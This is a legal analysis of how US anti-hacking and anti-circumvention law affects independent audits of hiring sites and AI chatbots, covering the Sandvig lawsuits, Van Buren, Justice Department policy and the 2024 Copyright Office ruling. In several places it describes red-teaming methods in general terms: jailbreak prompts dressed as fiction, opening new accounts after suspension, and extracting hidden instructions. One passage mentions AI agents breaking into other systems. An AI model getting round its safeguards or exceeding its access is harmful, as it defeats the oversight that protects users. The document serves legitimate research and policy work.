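# Removing CFAA and DMCA barriers to independent auditing of algorithmic systems

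## The 2016 proposal and the audits it was meant to protect

Algorithm auditing means testing an automated system to find out how it treats the people it sorts, ranks or answers. Academics, journalists and advocacy groups audit hiring sites, housing and advertising platforms and, more recently, AI chatbots. They often work without the operator's consent and sometimes break its written rules. In the United States, this raises questions under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works.

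In September 2016, the AI Now report by Kate Crawford and colleagues recommended changing the CFAA and the DMCA. The technology blog Boing Boing (2016) paraphrased the recommendation as modifying the two acts to clarify that "neither stands in the way of independent auditing of AI systems". Crawford and colleagues worried that AI could deepen inequality and erode accountability. They also observed that building and training AI costs so much that only a handful of large actors can do it. Outsiders who want to study such systems therefore have to test the ones that companies already run.

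mathbabe's *Reform the CFAA*, a July 2016 blog post, quoted a 2014 paper in which Christian Sandvig, Kevin Hamilton, Karrie Karahalios and Cedric Langbort had already asked for "auditing exceptions that are in the public interest". An exception is different from a clarification, which is enough only if the law already permits the audit and people are unsure that it does. If the law forbids the audit, Congress has to change the law.

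The report came out of a symposium at New York University on 7 July 2016. The AI Now Institute says that the university's Information Law Institute collaborated on the event with the White House's science office and the National Economic Council, and that 100 experts spent a day in a closed workshop on inequality, labor, ethics and healthcare before a public evening program. Crawford, then at Microsoft, and Meredith Whittaker, then at Google, co-chaired it, according to NYU Law's *NYU’s Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium on implications*. The 2016 recommendation is best attributed to the symposium rather than to the AI Now Institute, although Whittaker (2019), in *Written Testimony of Meredith Whittaker*, told a House committee that she and Crawford founded the institute that year. In July 2016 "AI Now" was the name of the symposium, and the institute does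 not appear as publisher until the second report, *AI Now 2017 Report*, by Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues (2017).

### Why auditors do not ask first

Since the 1970s, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development has run a national study about once a decade in which two testers of different races pose as equally qualified home-seekers and ask about the same homes. The study it published in 2013 covered 28 metropolitan areas and found that Black, Latino and Asian testers heard about and saw fewer homes than white testers. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) described this history in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2016), filed against the Justice Department on behalf of four academics and a news publisher. The complaint contrasts these housing tests with testing online, where most sites' terms of service prohibit the same kind of pretence.

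Asking a company for permission to audit its system would make the results unreliable. Two of the plaintiffs, the Northeastern University computer scientists Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, explained in the ACLU's *Plaintiffs’ Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2019) that companies can change their behavior during a test if they know it is coming. They have reason to do so, since a finding of bias may bring liability, embarrassment and the cost of re-engineering the system. A site that gives permission case by case can also favor the researchers least likely to criticize it.

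Companies can check their own systems, and some pay an outside firm to do it. Bhandari and Goodman (2016), in *ACLU Challenges Computer Crimes Law That is Thwarting Research on Discrimination Online*, agreed that they should, but doubted that a company would readily admit to a civil rights violation or give up a profitable tool. According to a Consumer Reports (2022) paper on algorithmic audits, commissioned audits are weak because the client picks the product, sets the scope and decides what to publish. HireVue, which sells video-interview software, hired an auditing firm after public criticism. The firm examined one narrow hiring test, but HireVue announced the audit as a success.

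### Four ways to audit

Consumer Reports adapted its four kinds of audit from the 2014 paper by Sandvig and his co-authors. In a **code audit**, the auditor reads the source code and usually runs it on training data and sample inputs. This normally requires the company's cooperation. Twitter, for example, published its image-cropping code after users noticed in 2020 that the software seemed to favor lighter, slimmer and younger faces. Without cooperation, the auditor has to extract or reverse engineer the code, which is when the CFAA and DMCA are most likely to apply. Even complete code may reveal little, because some harms appear only when the system processes particular data or interacts with a particular user.

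A **crowdsourced audit** relies on volunteers, who report what a system shows them or let the auditor see it. The auditor has to recruit a varied group, obtain consent and account for people with grievances signing up first. Causes are hard to isolate because each volunteer has a click history that the auditor never sees. A **scraping audit** instead uses a program that queries a site repeatedly and stores the answers. Some operators post a file called robots.txt, which lists pages such programs should not visit, but its legal force is unclear in most places. The two methods can overlap. Researchers at New York University gave volunteers a browser plug-in that copied the political ads Facebook showed them, and found ads missing from Facebook's public archive.

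In a **sock-puppet audit**, the auditor creates fake user profiles. The auditor can make two profiles identical except for one trait, so a difference in how the site treats them suggests that trait is the cause. The work is slow and expensive, the site may detect and delete the accounts, and enough fake users can disturb the system being tested. This method also conflicts with the terms of service more than any other. Wilson and Mislove stated in the ACLU filing that their kind of research has no adequate alternative to false profiles when it seeks to isolate a single characteristic.

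### The two statutes, and the contract

Congress enacted the CFAA in 1986, and The Washington Times (2016) described its purpose as guiding the prosecution of hackers and cybercriminals. The provision that worries auditors punishes anyone who deliberately enters a computer "without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and by doing so gets information from a protected computer, a category that includes any website. The act does not define "without authorization", but it defines exceeding authorized access as using permitted access to obtain or alter information that one "is not entitled so to obtain or alter". Prosecutors do not have to show harm or an intent to cause it. According to the ACLU complaint, a first violation carries up to one year in prison and a repeat violation up to ten. Federal prosecutors bring the criminal cases, and a person who suffers damage or loss from a violation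 can also sue.

Congress passed the DMCA in 1998 to protect copyrighted works in digital form. Section 1201 forbids circumvention, which means bypassing, removing or disabling an access control without the copyright owner's authority. Consumer Reports lists encryption, password-protected parts of websites and digital rights management software as possible access controls, and notes that the protected work may itself be software. The ban can apply even where copying the work would be fair use. Section 1201 also forbids trafficking in circumvention tools. Anyone injured by a violation can sue. Criminal charges require a willful violation for commercial advantage or private financial gain, so academic auditors mostly risk civil suits. The Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions every three years, and in 2024 refused one for AI research.

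An auditor who signs up to a site under a false name may be committing a crime under the CFAA, incurring civil liability under it, or only breaching a contract. If it is a crime, the government decides whether to charge, and the auditor may go to prison even if the site's owner never complains. If it creates civil liability under the statute, the owner decides whether to sue and has to show damage or loss. If it is only a breach of contract, the owner can sue only someone who accepted the terms, and the usual result is money or an order to stop. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such terms as unconscionable or contrary to public policy, but Consumer Reports thought this little comfort to a researcher who cannot afford to litigate against a large technology company. The owner can also close the account without going to court, as Facebook did to the New York University team in August 2021.

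In 2016 it was unclear when breaking a website's terms of service was a crime under the CFAA. Some courts had held that a person who broke a site's terms exceeded authorized access, and the Justice Department wrote in its manual that limited authority was "relatively easy to prove" where written terms restricted it. The ACLU argued that this reading let companies define the scope of criminal law through their terms of service. The Supreme Court has since narrowed the statute.

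### Two test cases

**Case A is a sock-puppet audit of a hiring site.** It follows the design Wilson and Mislove described in the ACLU filing, but the numbers are invented. A research team creates 500 matched pairs of job-seeker profiles on a site whose terms ban fake accounts. The profiles in each pair have equivalent education, experience and skills, but one has a name common among white Americans and the other a name common among Black Americans. A coin toss decides which profile in each pair is posted first. All 1,000 profiles list the same fictitious high school. The team then opens an employer account and posts a fictitious job. It searches for candidates, filters by the school so that only its own profiles appear, and records their order.

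The team limits itself to one request every 10 to 30 seconds, as Wilson and Mislove typically do. At ten requests per profile, building the accounts takes 28 to 83 hours. The team labels the job and the profiles as fake to keep real users away, and deletes everything at the end.

If names play no part in the ranking, the white-named profile should come first in about 250 of the 500 pairs, give or take 22. Suppose it comes first in 300, and the white-named profiles rank 480th on average while the Black-named ones rank 521st. Chance alone would produce a split that lopsided, in either direction, about once in 100,000 runs. Since nothing else differs systematically within the pairs, the team can attribute the 41-place gap to the name or to something the software infers from it. The team can't tell from this test whether anyone intended the gap. Nor can it tell how many real applicants lost an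 interview, because 41 places matter a great deal near the top of a list and hardly at all at place 700.

The team needs many fake accounts because, with 50 pairs instead of 500, the same 60–40 split would occur by chance in about one run in five. The site's terms forbid even one fake account, and such terms are common. In 2016 the ACLU checked ten popular employment sites, including LinkedIn, Indeed and Monster, and found that all ten banned both false information and scraping, while four banned second accounts. However, the team in Case A sees only what the site shows to any account holder.

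**Case B is an outside test of a hosted chatbot**, a language model that runs on the provider's servers and that users reach through an account. The auditor signs up under a real name and pays the normal price. Half of the test checks for bias. The auditor sends 1,000 pairs of prompts asking what salary to offer an applicant, with only the name changed within each pair, and compares the answers. The other half is red teaming, which means deliberately probing the system for harmful or insecure behavior. The auditor sends 1,000 prompts meant to get past the model's refusals, for instance by presenting a request for dangerous instructions as a scene in a novel. If 40 succeed, the safeguards failed on 4 percent of these attempts, but that figure doesn't estimate how often an ordinary user encounters harmful output.

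The provider's usage policy prohibits attempts to bypass its safeguards. Halfway through the test, the provider suspends the account, and the auditor opens another to finish. The auditor never sees the model's code or its weights, the numbers set during training. Most of what the test finds would not be a security flaw in the usual sense, which matters because existing US protections refer explicitly to security research. Sandvig was already using the term broadly in 2016, in The Parallax's *Legality of scientific research at stake in CFAA lawsuit (Q&A)*: "in a sense, we're all security researchers now."

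### Did the laws deter research?

The researchers who sued in 2016 said they feared prosecution. Sandvig told The Parallax that companies could use the CFAA to stop his research if they wanted. But The Verge's report on the day of the lawsuit, *New ACLU lawsuit takes on the internet’s most hated hacking law*, noted "no known instances" of a CFAA prosecution for such research.

These two pieces of evidence are compatible, and each is weaker than it looks. The plaintiffs' statements are good evidence of how people in the field saw the risk, but people suing over a law have to describe their fear of it. The fear had not stopped Sandvig and Karahalios, who the ACLU complaint acknowledges had already begun work that broke websites' terms and planned to continue. Deterred researchers are more likely to be people who never started, perhaps because a university ethics board objected, and such projects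 leave little trace. The ACLU told The Verge that the law was driving away researchers and review boards, but gave no count of either. Whittaker's later testimony about "overbroad laws used to threaten scientists, journalists, and algorithmic auditors" cites the same lawsuit, so it adds no independent case.

The absence of known prosecutions suggests that the chance of a criminal charge was low, but it does not prove that the chance was zero. Some charges may have gone unrecorded. According to the ACLU's 2019 filing, which relies on the deposition of the Justice Department's computer-crime chief, John T. Lynch Jr., the department had no complete record of charges over terms-of-service violations, and local federal prosecutors did not always report them. Lynch testified that the department had no interest in prosecuting harmless violations, but he would not rule out prosecution of the plaintiffs'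 planned work. The department had brought at least two cases based on terms-of-service violations, neither against researchers. A count of prosecutions also leaves out private lawsuits and lawyers' letters, which may frighten a university just as much.

The CFAA seems to have made this research riskier and given cautious institutions a reason to refuse it. Nobody had measured how many audits it prevented, and a survey of abandoned projects or the files of ethics boards would have been better evidence than either side offered. There was even less evidence that section 1201 hindered audits. The lawsuit challenged only the CFAA, and the complaints about copyright locks came mainly on behalf of security researchers. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2017), an advocacy group, wrote that both statutes had a chilling effect on these researchers, and New America's *Cybersecurity Research Shouldn’t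 Be a Crime* described them as working in fear of threats, lawsuits and criminal penalties.

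## Unauthorized access: what the anti-hacking law forbids an auditor to do

An auditor's legal risk under the CFAA depends on the meaning of "without authorization" and "exceeds authorized access" in 18 U.S.C. 1030(a)(2)(C). Courts and prosecutors have read these phrases in two ways. On the broad reading, a site's owner sets the limits of authorization in writing, so a person who breaks the terms of service acts without authorization or exceeds it. On the narrow reading, only a barrier in the computer system itself, such as a login, counts as a limit.

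Case A, the audit with 1,000 fake job-seeker profiles, looks like a crime on the broad reading but only a breach of contract on the narrow one. Yet the judge in the researchers' lawsuit initially found that an audit of this kind would be a crime even under a narrow reading, then reversed that conclusion two years later.

### The Sandvig lawsuit

The ACLU filed the suit on 29 June 2016, and its name changed as new attorneys general took office. Christian Sandvig of the University of Michigan and Karrie Karahalios of the University of Illinois wanted to test property websites. They were writing bots, programs that browse as a person would. Each bot would build several user profiles and behave in ways that correlate with being of a particular race. The researchers could then compare the homes shown to each profile to find out whether this behavior changed the listings. Wilson and Mislove planned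 the hiring audit on which Case A is modeled. The fifth plaintiff, First Look Media Works, publishes the news site The Intercept and wanted its journalists to be able to investigate websites too.

The plaintiffs assumed that the CFAA covered every violation of a site's terms, instead of arguing for a narrower reading that excluded their conduct. They argued that the law, read this broadly, was unconstitutional because it restricted speech and the right to petition the government, was too vague, and let private companies write criminal law.

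In *Sandvig v. Sessions* (2018), Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia first had to decide whether the plaintiffs could sue, since nobody had threatened to prosecute them. The Justice Department pointed to its 2014 charging policy, which discouraged cases over harmless violations, and to its computer-crime chief's statement that he did not expect a prosecution. Bates found these assurances too weak to bar the suit. The policy said only that prosecution "may not be warranted", and the department had twice brought charges based partly on violations of a site's terms. One case was against a woman who had opened a false Myspace account to bully her daughter's teenage classmate, and the other was against ticket resellers who had also defeated technical barriers on Ticketmaster.

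Bates then held that the statute restricts which information a person reaches, not why they want it, how they collect it or what they do with it afterwards. Scraping a page that anyone can open is a way of recording it, like using a tape recorder instead of taking notes. Publishing the results also fell outside the statute. So did the planned use of bots, because a bot only does faster what its maker could do by hand. The property study therefore would not violate the statute.

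Bates held that the hiring study, however, would violate the CFAA by creating fictitious accounts on employment sites, because an account gives access to information that ordinary visitors cannot see. He disagreed with the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who had argued that a login which accepts any username and password is no real barrier. Wilson and Mislove therefore still had to rely on their constitutional claims. Bates let only the free-speech claim continue, because harmless lies have some First Amendment protection and the government had offered no evidence that punishing a false name on a sign-up form would help prevent digital theft or trespass. He dismissed the other claims, largely because his narrow reading of the CFAA had removed the problems they described.

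### The ruling of March 2020

Before the court's next ruling, Wilson and Mislove had named LinkedIn, Monster, Glassdoor and Entelo as sites they meant to study, and Wilson had obtained funding and ethics approval. On 27 March 2020, in *Sandvig v. Barr*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia returned to the meaning of "without authorization". Judge Bates reasoned that the phrase makes sense only if some parts of the internet require permission and others don't. In his reading, a website is open to everyone unless its owner requires permission to access it.

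The government argued that almost any restriction on entry would be enough to make access unauthorized. On its view, if a homepage made entry conditional on a single term of service, a visitor who broke that term would be trespassing. Bates rejected this because terms of service are long, change often and may sit in fine print at the bottom of a page, so they do not give fair warning of a crime. Letting owners define the offense would also turn "each website into its own criminal jurisdiction". When a criminal statute remains ambiguous, courts prefer the reading that favors the defendant and avoids a constitutional problem.

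Bates held that access is unauthorized when someone bypasses an "authentication gate", a term he took from Kerr. The gate is a check, such as a password, that makes users show they are the person entitled to the information. Someone who logs in with a stolen password bypasses it. Wilson and Mislove would use passwords they had created themselves and pay where a site charged, so they would enter like any other customer. Bates read "exceeds authorized access" in the same way, though he took no position on employees who break their employer's computer rules.

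Bates's ruling that the research was not a crime gave the researchers the answer they needed, but it also meant there was no longer a live dispute about whether punishing the research would violate the First Amendment. He therefore dismissed the case as moot, without issuing an injunction to enforce the ruling. He left the constitutional question unanswered, as courts generally do when they can decide a case on other grounds.

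The ruling has limited authority because a federal trial judge's decision does not bind other judges, even in the same courthouse. The ACLU's *Sandvig v. Barr* page lists no appeal, and the Supreme Court cited the decision in 2021 without noting any reversal. Bates did not decide whether a cease-and-desist letter can end a person's authorization to use a public site, or whether a researcher may pass a check by submitting false or borrowed business details. Wilson had once used borrowed details on CareerBuilder, and both researchers had to tell the court that their new study would not involve real-world business credentials.

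### Gates up or down

The Supreme Court took up the statute in a case unrelated to research. Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant, searched a police database for a license plate in return for about $5,000, in what turned out to be an FBI sting. He used his own valid login, but his department allowed searches only for police work. A jury convicted him under the CFAA, and the judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

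In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the judgment against Van Buren. Much of the argument concerned the word "so" in the act's definition of exceeding authorized access, which covers information that a person "is not entitled so to obtain". The government took "so" to mean "in those circumstances", which would make any limit stated anywhere count, including one in a private contract. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, took it to mean "by using a computer that one may access". Under her reading, an employee violates this provision by getting into a folder that is off limits, but not by opening a permitted folder for a bad reason.

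Barrett called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", meaning that a person either can or cannot enter a system or a particular part of it. She warned that the government's reading would criminalize using a pseudonym on Facebook, and she cited a brief by Karahalios and others about online civil-rights testing.

That is good for auditors, but the court did not settle what counts as a gate. In a footnote quoted by JD Supra, it declined to decide whether only technological limits count or whether courts should "also look to limits contained in contracts or policies". The American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* described lingering uncertainty about cease-and-desist letters and other limits that do not rely on code. Suppose a hiring site's terms bar researchers from opening accounts. That rule restricts who may enter rather than why, so the footnote leaves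 room for a court to treat it as a closed gate. Barrett's reasoning weighs against that reading, since she objected to making a crime depend on how private parties word their policies.

### The Justice Department's policy

Under the Department of Justice's May 2022 policy on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, its prosecutors may charge someone with exceeding authorized access only if code or configuration divides the computer into areas and the person knowingly entered a forbidden one. A contract can still matter if it bars someone from particular files or accounts in all circumstances. But the department says that "creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing, or rental websites" might breach a contract, and that such a breach alone would not end a user's authorization.

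The policy also says prosecutors should decline to charge good-faith security research, defined as testing done solely to find or fix security flaws, in a way designed to avoid harm. The team in Case A does not need this exception, because it never goes beyond its access. The exception matters to people who do, but it does not cover those looking for bias or harmful output. Andrew Crocker of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told SC Media that the policy was "a good start" but no substitute for reforming the Act, and criticized the word "solely".

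In *Request to Develop a Charging Policy under the CFAA* (2024), HackerOne asked the Justice Department to cover good-faith AI testing for harms other than security flaws. The company runs programs through which outside researchers report flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. In October 2025, it told the White House science office in *Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* that the department's policy still did not explicitly protect such work. As of May 2026, the prosecutors' manual still contained the May 2022 version of the policy.

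Even a wider policy would be less secure than a statute, because the department can withdraw a policy and defendants cannot enforce it in court. But the current policy is much firmer than the assurance Bates dismissed in 2018, since the department now states that a case based solely on a public website's terms "may not be brought".

### What companies can still do

The Justice Department's policy has no effect on civil claims under the CFAA or on state law, as the law firm Jenner & Block pointed out in *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research*. A company suing under the CFAA still has to prove unauthorized access, so the narrow reading helps auditors here too. The company also has to show loss, usually at least $5,000 within a year. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court described loss and damage as technological harms, such as corrupted files, which a slow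 and careful audit is unlikely to cause.

State computer-crime laws can forbid more than the CFAA does. California punishes people who knowingly access a computer and take or use data without permission. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in 2015 that the access itself need not be unauthorized. So an auditor who complies with the CFAA may still have to check the law of the state where the site operates.

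Contract law alone can be enough to stop a scraper, as hiQ Labs discovered. hiQ scraped public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees were likely to quit. When LinkedIn sent it a cease-and-desist letter in 2017, hiQ sued to keep its access. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ, reasoning that the CFAA's ban on access without authorization probably does not apply to pages anyone can view without a password. The Supreme Court sent the case back after deciding Van Buren, and in 2022 the Ninth Circuit reached the same result. But both rulings were preliminary and addressed whether hiQ could keep scraping while the case continued.

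hiQ eventually lost. In November 2022 the trial judge found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, both by scraping and through contractors who used fake accounts. The next month it agreed to a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction. It also accepted liability under the CFAA for using fake accounts to reach password-protected pages. No judge had to decide that last point, so it sets no precedent, but it is awkward for anyone relying on Case A.

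Without going to court, Facebook stopped New York University's Ad Observatory, a project whose volunteers shared the political ads they saw. In October 2020 it demanded that the researchers stop, and in August 2021 it closed their accounts, citing its privacy obligations to the Federal Trade Commission. An official at the commission publicly rejected that explanation.

X Corp., which owns the social network formerly called Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023. The nonprofit had scraped posts for its reports and used another group's login to a social-media analytics service. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024. He found that X had not shown the kind of loss the CFAA requires, and that X was using its contract claim to recover advertising revenue lost because of what the center had published. X appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The dismissal suggests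 that companies cannot easily recover damages for the effects of a critical report, but the center had to defend itself for eight months to win it.

### The answer in Case A

The team in Case A very probably commits no federal crime. It opens accounts that the site offers to anyone, logs in with its own passwords and sees search results that any employer account would show. Bates approved almost exactly this plan, Van Buren supports the result, and Justice Department policy rules out a charge based on the fake accounts alone. A civil CFAA claim should also fail, but this is less certain because the policy doesn't bind private companies and the Supreme Court has not ruled on fictitious accounts.

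The team does break its contract with the site, but if the audit caused no measurable harm, any damages should be small. The answer under the CFAA could change if the site gives employer accounts only to verified businesses and the team submits a fake license, a question Bates expressly left open.

A team that scrapes only public pages faces less legal risk. It has no access barrier to bypass, and a visitor who never clicked "I agree" may not have accepted any terms.

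**Scraping behind a login** is riskier. Bates's reasoning still helps if the program copies only what the account holder may see, because a ban on automated copying limits the manner of use. But the Ninth Circuit's rulings for hiQ concerned pages open to the public, and a team with an account has clearly accepted the terms. If the program gets into other people's private accounts, the team has exceeded its authorized access on either reading.

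**Returning after a ban** is the most dangerous variant. The Justice Department considers authorization over once an owner expressly revokes it, for instance in a cease-and-desist letter that the recipient receives and understands. The Ninth Circuit took a similar view in its 2016 ruling in Facebook's suit against Power Ventures, which kept collecting data with users' permission after Facebook had told it to stop. An auditor could reply that access is still authorized because the sign-up page remains open to everyone. However, an owner who tells a named person to stay out has given much clearer notice than any terms of service, so Bates's objection to unread fine print no longer applies.

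The auditor in Case B runs this risk because they opened a second chatbot account after the provider suspended the first. An automated suspension may be less explicit than a lawyer's letter, and it may apply to the account rather than the person. Still, the auditor could not count on the research exception, because it covers work done solely for security and half of this test is for bias.

### Should the law reach further?

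Site owners have good reasons to want a stronger law. People may post personal details for other members to read without expecting a program to copy a million profiles. Fraudsters also use fake accounts, and an owner often can't tell a fraudster's account from a professor's. The government also argued in Sandvig that landowners may exclude whomever they choose. Van Buren's conduct is perhaps the best argument for the broad reading, since he took money to search a confidential police database and the narrow reading put that outside the Act.

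Fraud is the easiest of these concerns to answer, because the CFAA already punishes it under a separate provision that requires intent to defraud. Another provision covers damage to computers and can apply to scraping aggressive enough to disable a site. A police officer who sells information can face corruption charges.

Privacy is a harder case, because a slow scraper with a genuine account could copy a great deal of personal data without defrauding anyone or slowing the site. But if violating terms of service were the crime, the law would protect whatever the site's owner chose to put in them, which might be users' privacy or the owner's reputation. The plaintiffs in Sandvig described sites whose terms forbade disparagement. A law against misusing personal data would address the harm more directly.

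In 2026 there is also debate about using the Act against AI companies whose agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) break into other organizations' systems. A broad reading of authorization would add little here, because an agent that gets past a password or uses stolen credentials lacks authorization even on the narrow reading. The difficulty is proving intent, since the statute applies to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer, and the company may not have ordered the break-in or known about it. Congress could make companies liable for failing to control their agents without changing what authorization means for an auditor.

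## Circumvention: what section 1201 forbids, and the exemption refused to AI researchers

An auditor who complies with the CFAA can still be liable under section 1201 for breaking a technical lock. Copyright law treats computer programs as literary works, so section 1201 may cover a lock on the software behind a hiring site or a chatbot.

Section 1201 defines an access control as a measure that ordinarily "requires the application of information, or a process or a treatment", with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access to the work. A login page fits this definition because a user has to supply a password, and encryption fits because a device has to apply a key. Circumvention includes descrambling or decrypting a work, and avoiding, bypassing, removing, disabling or impairing an access control.

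Circumvention may violate section 1201 even when its purpose is lawful. Fair use permits some unlicensed copying for research or criticism, but it is a defense to copyright infringement, and circumvention is a separate violation. In 2001 the federal appeals court in New York held in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* that section 1201 applies regardless of what a person does with the work after circumventing its protection. Another appeals court later required some connection with infringement, but in 2010 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, where most large AI companies are based, refused to require one.

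A successful plaintiff can choose statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention instead of proving a loss, so the penalties can add up quickly. The auditor in Case B sends 1,000 prompts meant to get past a chatbot's refusals. If a court counted every prompt as an act of circumvention, the damages would range from $200,000 to $2.5 million. If it counted only the 40 that succeeded, they would range from $8,000 to $100,000. A court can reduce the award for someone who had no reason to know the act was illegal, and must waive it for a nonprofit university that proves it had no reason to know. A first criminal offense carries up to five years in prison and a $500,000 fine, but nonprofit educational institutions are exempt from the criminal provisions.

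### Exceptions, permanent and temporary

Congress wrote narrow, permanent exceptions into the statute for libraries and schools, government investigations, reverse engineering, encryption research, the protection of minors, the protection of personal information, and security testing. None covers tests for bias, and the security testing exception requires permission from the computer's owner or operator, which an outside auditor usually lacks.

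The triennial rulemaking is meant to protect lawful uses that these exceptions don't cover. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, takes evidence and makes a recommendation to the Librarian of Congress, who can grant exemptions that last three years. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), a petitioner must show that the exemption would cover copyrighted works, that the planned use is likely to be lawful, and that section 1201 itself is hindering that use or probably will within three years. Speculation and minor inconvenience are not enough. The Librarian cannot excuse anyone from a contract or another statute, or legalize the distribution of circumvention tools.

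One temporary exemption covers good-faith security research on computer programs. The researcher must work on a lawfully acquired device, or on a computer whose owner or operator has given permission. The sole purpose must be to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability, and the researcher must work in an environment designed to avoid harm. The researcher must use the results mainly to make such devices or their users safer or more secure, and must not handle them in a way that facilitates copyright infringement.

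Trustworthiness research can fail the purpose condition even when the researcher owns the device. Suppose an auditor decrypts a résumé-screening program on their own computer and finds that it gives lower scores to applicants with names common among Black Americans. The auditor has found discrimination, but nothing an intruder could exploit. Or suppose an auditor breaks the lock on a talking toy and finds that its chatbot encourages a child to self-harm. That is plainly a safety problem, but the exemption mentions safety only in relation to how the results are used. The testing itself must still concern a security flaw or vulnerability.

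### The petition for AI research

In the rulemaking that opened in June 2023, a petitioner named Weiss asked for an exemption to study bias in generative AI models. The Copyright Office labeled the request Proposed Class 4. Weiss did not attend the hearing, and other supporters made most of the case. They included HackerOne, the policy firm OpenPolicy, a group of academic researchers, and the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that campaigns for legal protections for security research. These supporters wanted the exemption to cover all kinds of AI and all trustworthiness research, including tests for discrimination, toxic output and copyright infringement.

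Senator Mark Warner and the Justice Department's computer-crime section wrote to the Office about the value of such research. The department's letter came from John T. Lynch Jr., the official who had declined to rule out prosecuting the Sandvig plaintiffs.

The opponents included the organizations that license DVD and Blu-ray encryption, an app developers' association, and a coalition representing film, music, video game and news companies. They were mostly worried about entertainment. They feared that an exemption for any computer running AI would let people break the locks on films, because AI was appearing in televisions and disc players.

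At the hearing in April 2024, the Office asked the supporters what they would circumvent. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing* (2024) records an answer from Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council that closely resembles Case B. In his example, a researcher testing for discrimination loses an account because of their prompts and opens another with a new email address, and perhaps a new credit card and internet address, although the terms allow only one account per user. Amit Elazari of OpenPolicy gave sock-puppet audits as another example and cited the Sandvig case.

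David Taylor, counsel for the DVD licensing body, replied that the only way he knew of to circumvent a password was a brute-force attack, in which a program guesses until it finds the right one. He argued that section 1201 did not cover breaking terms of use. Nobody had proposed a brute-force attack. Steven Englund, for the entertainment and news companies, defended the restrictions, saying that limits on accounts and requests stop some users from taking scarce computing capacity from others.

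### Why the Librarian refused

The Librarian denied the exemption in October 2024 on the advice of the Register, Shira Perlmutter. Her main reason was that the obstacles came from companies' control over their own platforms. A provider can suspend an account whether or not section 1201 applies, so an exemption would not restore the researcher's access. She limited her analysis to generative AI offered as an online service because the supporters had given almost no evidence about anything else.

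Perlmutter called the research valuable and did not think it was harmful or likely to infringe copyright. She found that if any copying did amount to infringement on its face, all four fair-use factors would favor the researchers. She also doubted that most of their methods were circumvention.

**Extra accounts and suspensions.** A password system is an access control, but someone who enters a valid password has not bypassed it. Most federal trial courts that have considered the question agree, even where the person had no right to use the password. In 2004, for example, a New York court found no circumvention by a company accused of using someone else's login. Perlmutter applied the same reasoning to researchers who open new accounts after a ban or use their accounts in ways the terms forbid, though hacking the login system would be different.

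**Rate limits** cap how many requests a user can send in a given time. Perlmutter found that they do not meet the definition of an access control, because they require users to refrain from an action rather than to supply information. A program that waits longer after each error message is complying with the limit, and OpenAI's documentation explained how to write one. She was more cautious about researchers who switch internet addresses, because the record contained little evidence on the practice. But she cited a 2016 Indiana ruling that blocking traffic from certain internet providers was not an access control when the same site remained reachable through others.

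**Prompting.** Providers train models to refuse, add hidden instructions to users' prompts, and filter inputs and outputs. Perlmutter found that none of these safeguards requires a user to supply anything to gain access, since countless ordinary prompts pass through them. A jailbreak prompt, worded to get an answer the model would normally refuse, is processed like any other prompt. She thought adding strings of seemingly random characters to a prompt came closest to traditional circumvention, but doubted that even this disabled anything. It was also unclear whether a chatbot user ever reaches the copyrighted code, or whether copyright protects the models themselves.

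The supporters also had little evidence that section 1201 had deterred anyone. They cited researchers who had cut short their tests of Ernie, a chatbot made by the Chinese company Baidu, for fear of suspension. Those researchers had not said that copyright law stopped them from getting around a suspension. Midjourney, an image-generation company, banned another researcher twice, but the researcher opened two more accounts and finished the project. The company banned those accounts too and kept the subscription fees, but there was no sign that it had threatened a section 1201 claim.

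Asking for documented cases of deterrence is a demanding test, but the supporters had a more serious problem. To win the exemption, they had to show that their own methods probably broke the law. Perlmutter also warned that granting an unnecessary exemption might imply that similar work without one was illegal.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that the Register must consult, recommended granting the exemption. It agreed with her about accounts and rate limits, but thought that using a jailbreak prompt to extract instructions that the provider had trained the model to keep secret would be circumvention. It also gave more weight than she did to researchers' statements that they feared liability.

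The NTIA's example is probably the strongest counterargument to Perlmutter's reading, because those instructions are a text that the provider may own and has tried to hide from users. The example is much less persuasive for a bias test, which is not meant to retrieve any hidden work.

As a fallback, the NTIA suggested interpreting the existing security exemption to include some trustworthiness research, arguing that biased or harmful output can be a security flaw. Perlmutter declined, partly because nobody had petitioned to expand that exemption. She also said that its conditions on devices and permission would still exclude most tests of hosted systems. Dropping those conditions, as the NTIA proposed for the new exemption, would have raised concerns about abuse and about the computing costs researchers might impose on providers.

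### How much of a win was it?

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* called the reasons for the denial "actually good news" and read them as confirming that prompt injection, jailbreak prompts and new accounts do not by themselves violate section 1201. The center hosts the Hacking Policy Council, which had asked the Office for this clarification. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, also wrote in *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* that the ruling had lessened researchers' legal risk.

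That is broadly right, but the center put it too strongly. Perlmutter was fairly definite about accounts. She was more careful about prompting, and concluded there, on a limited record, that section 1201 was unlikely to apply. She added that she was not approving using accounts in breach of a platform's terms.

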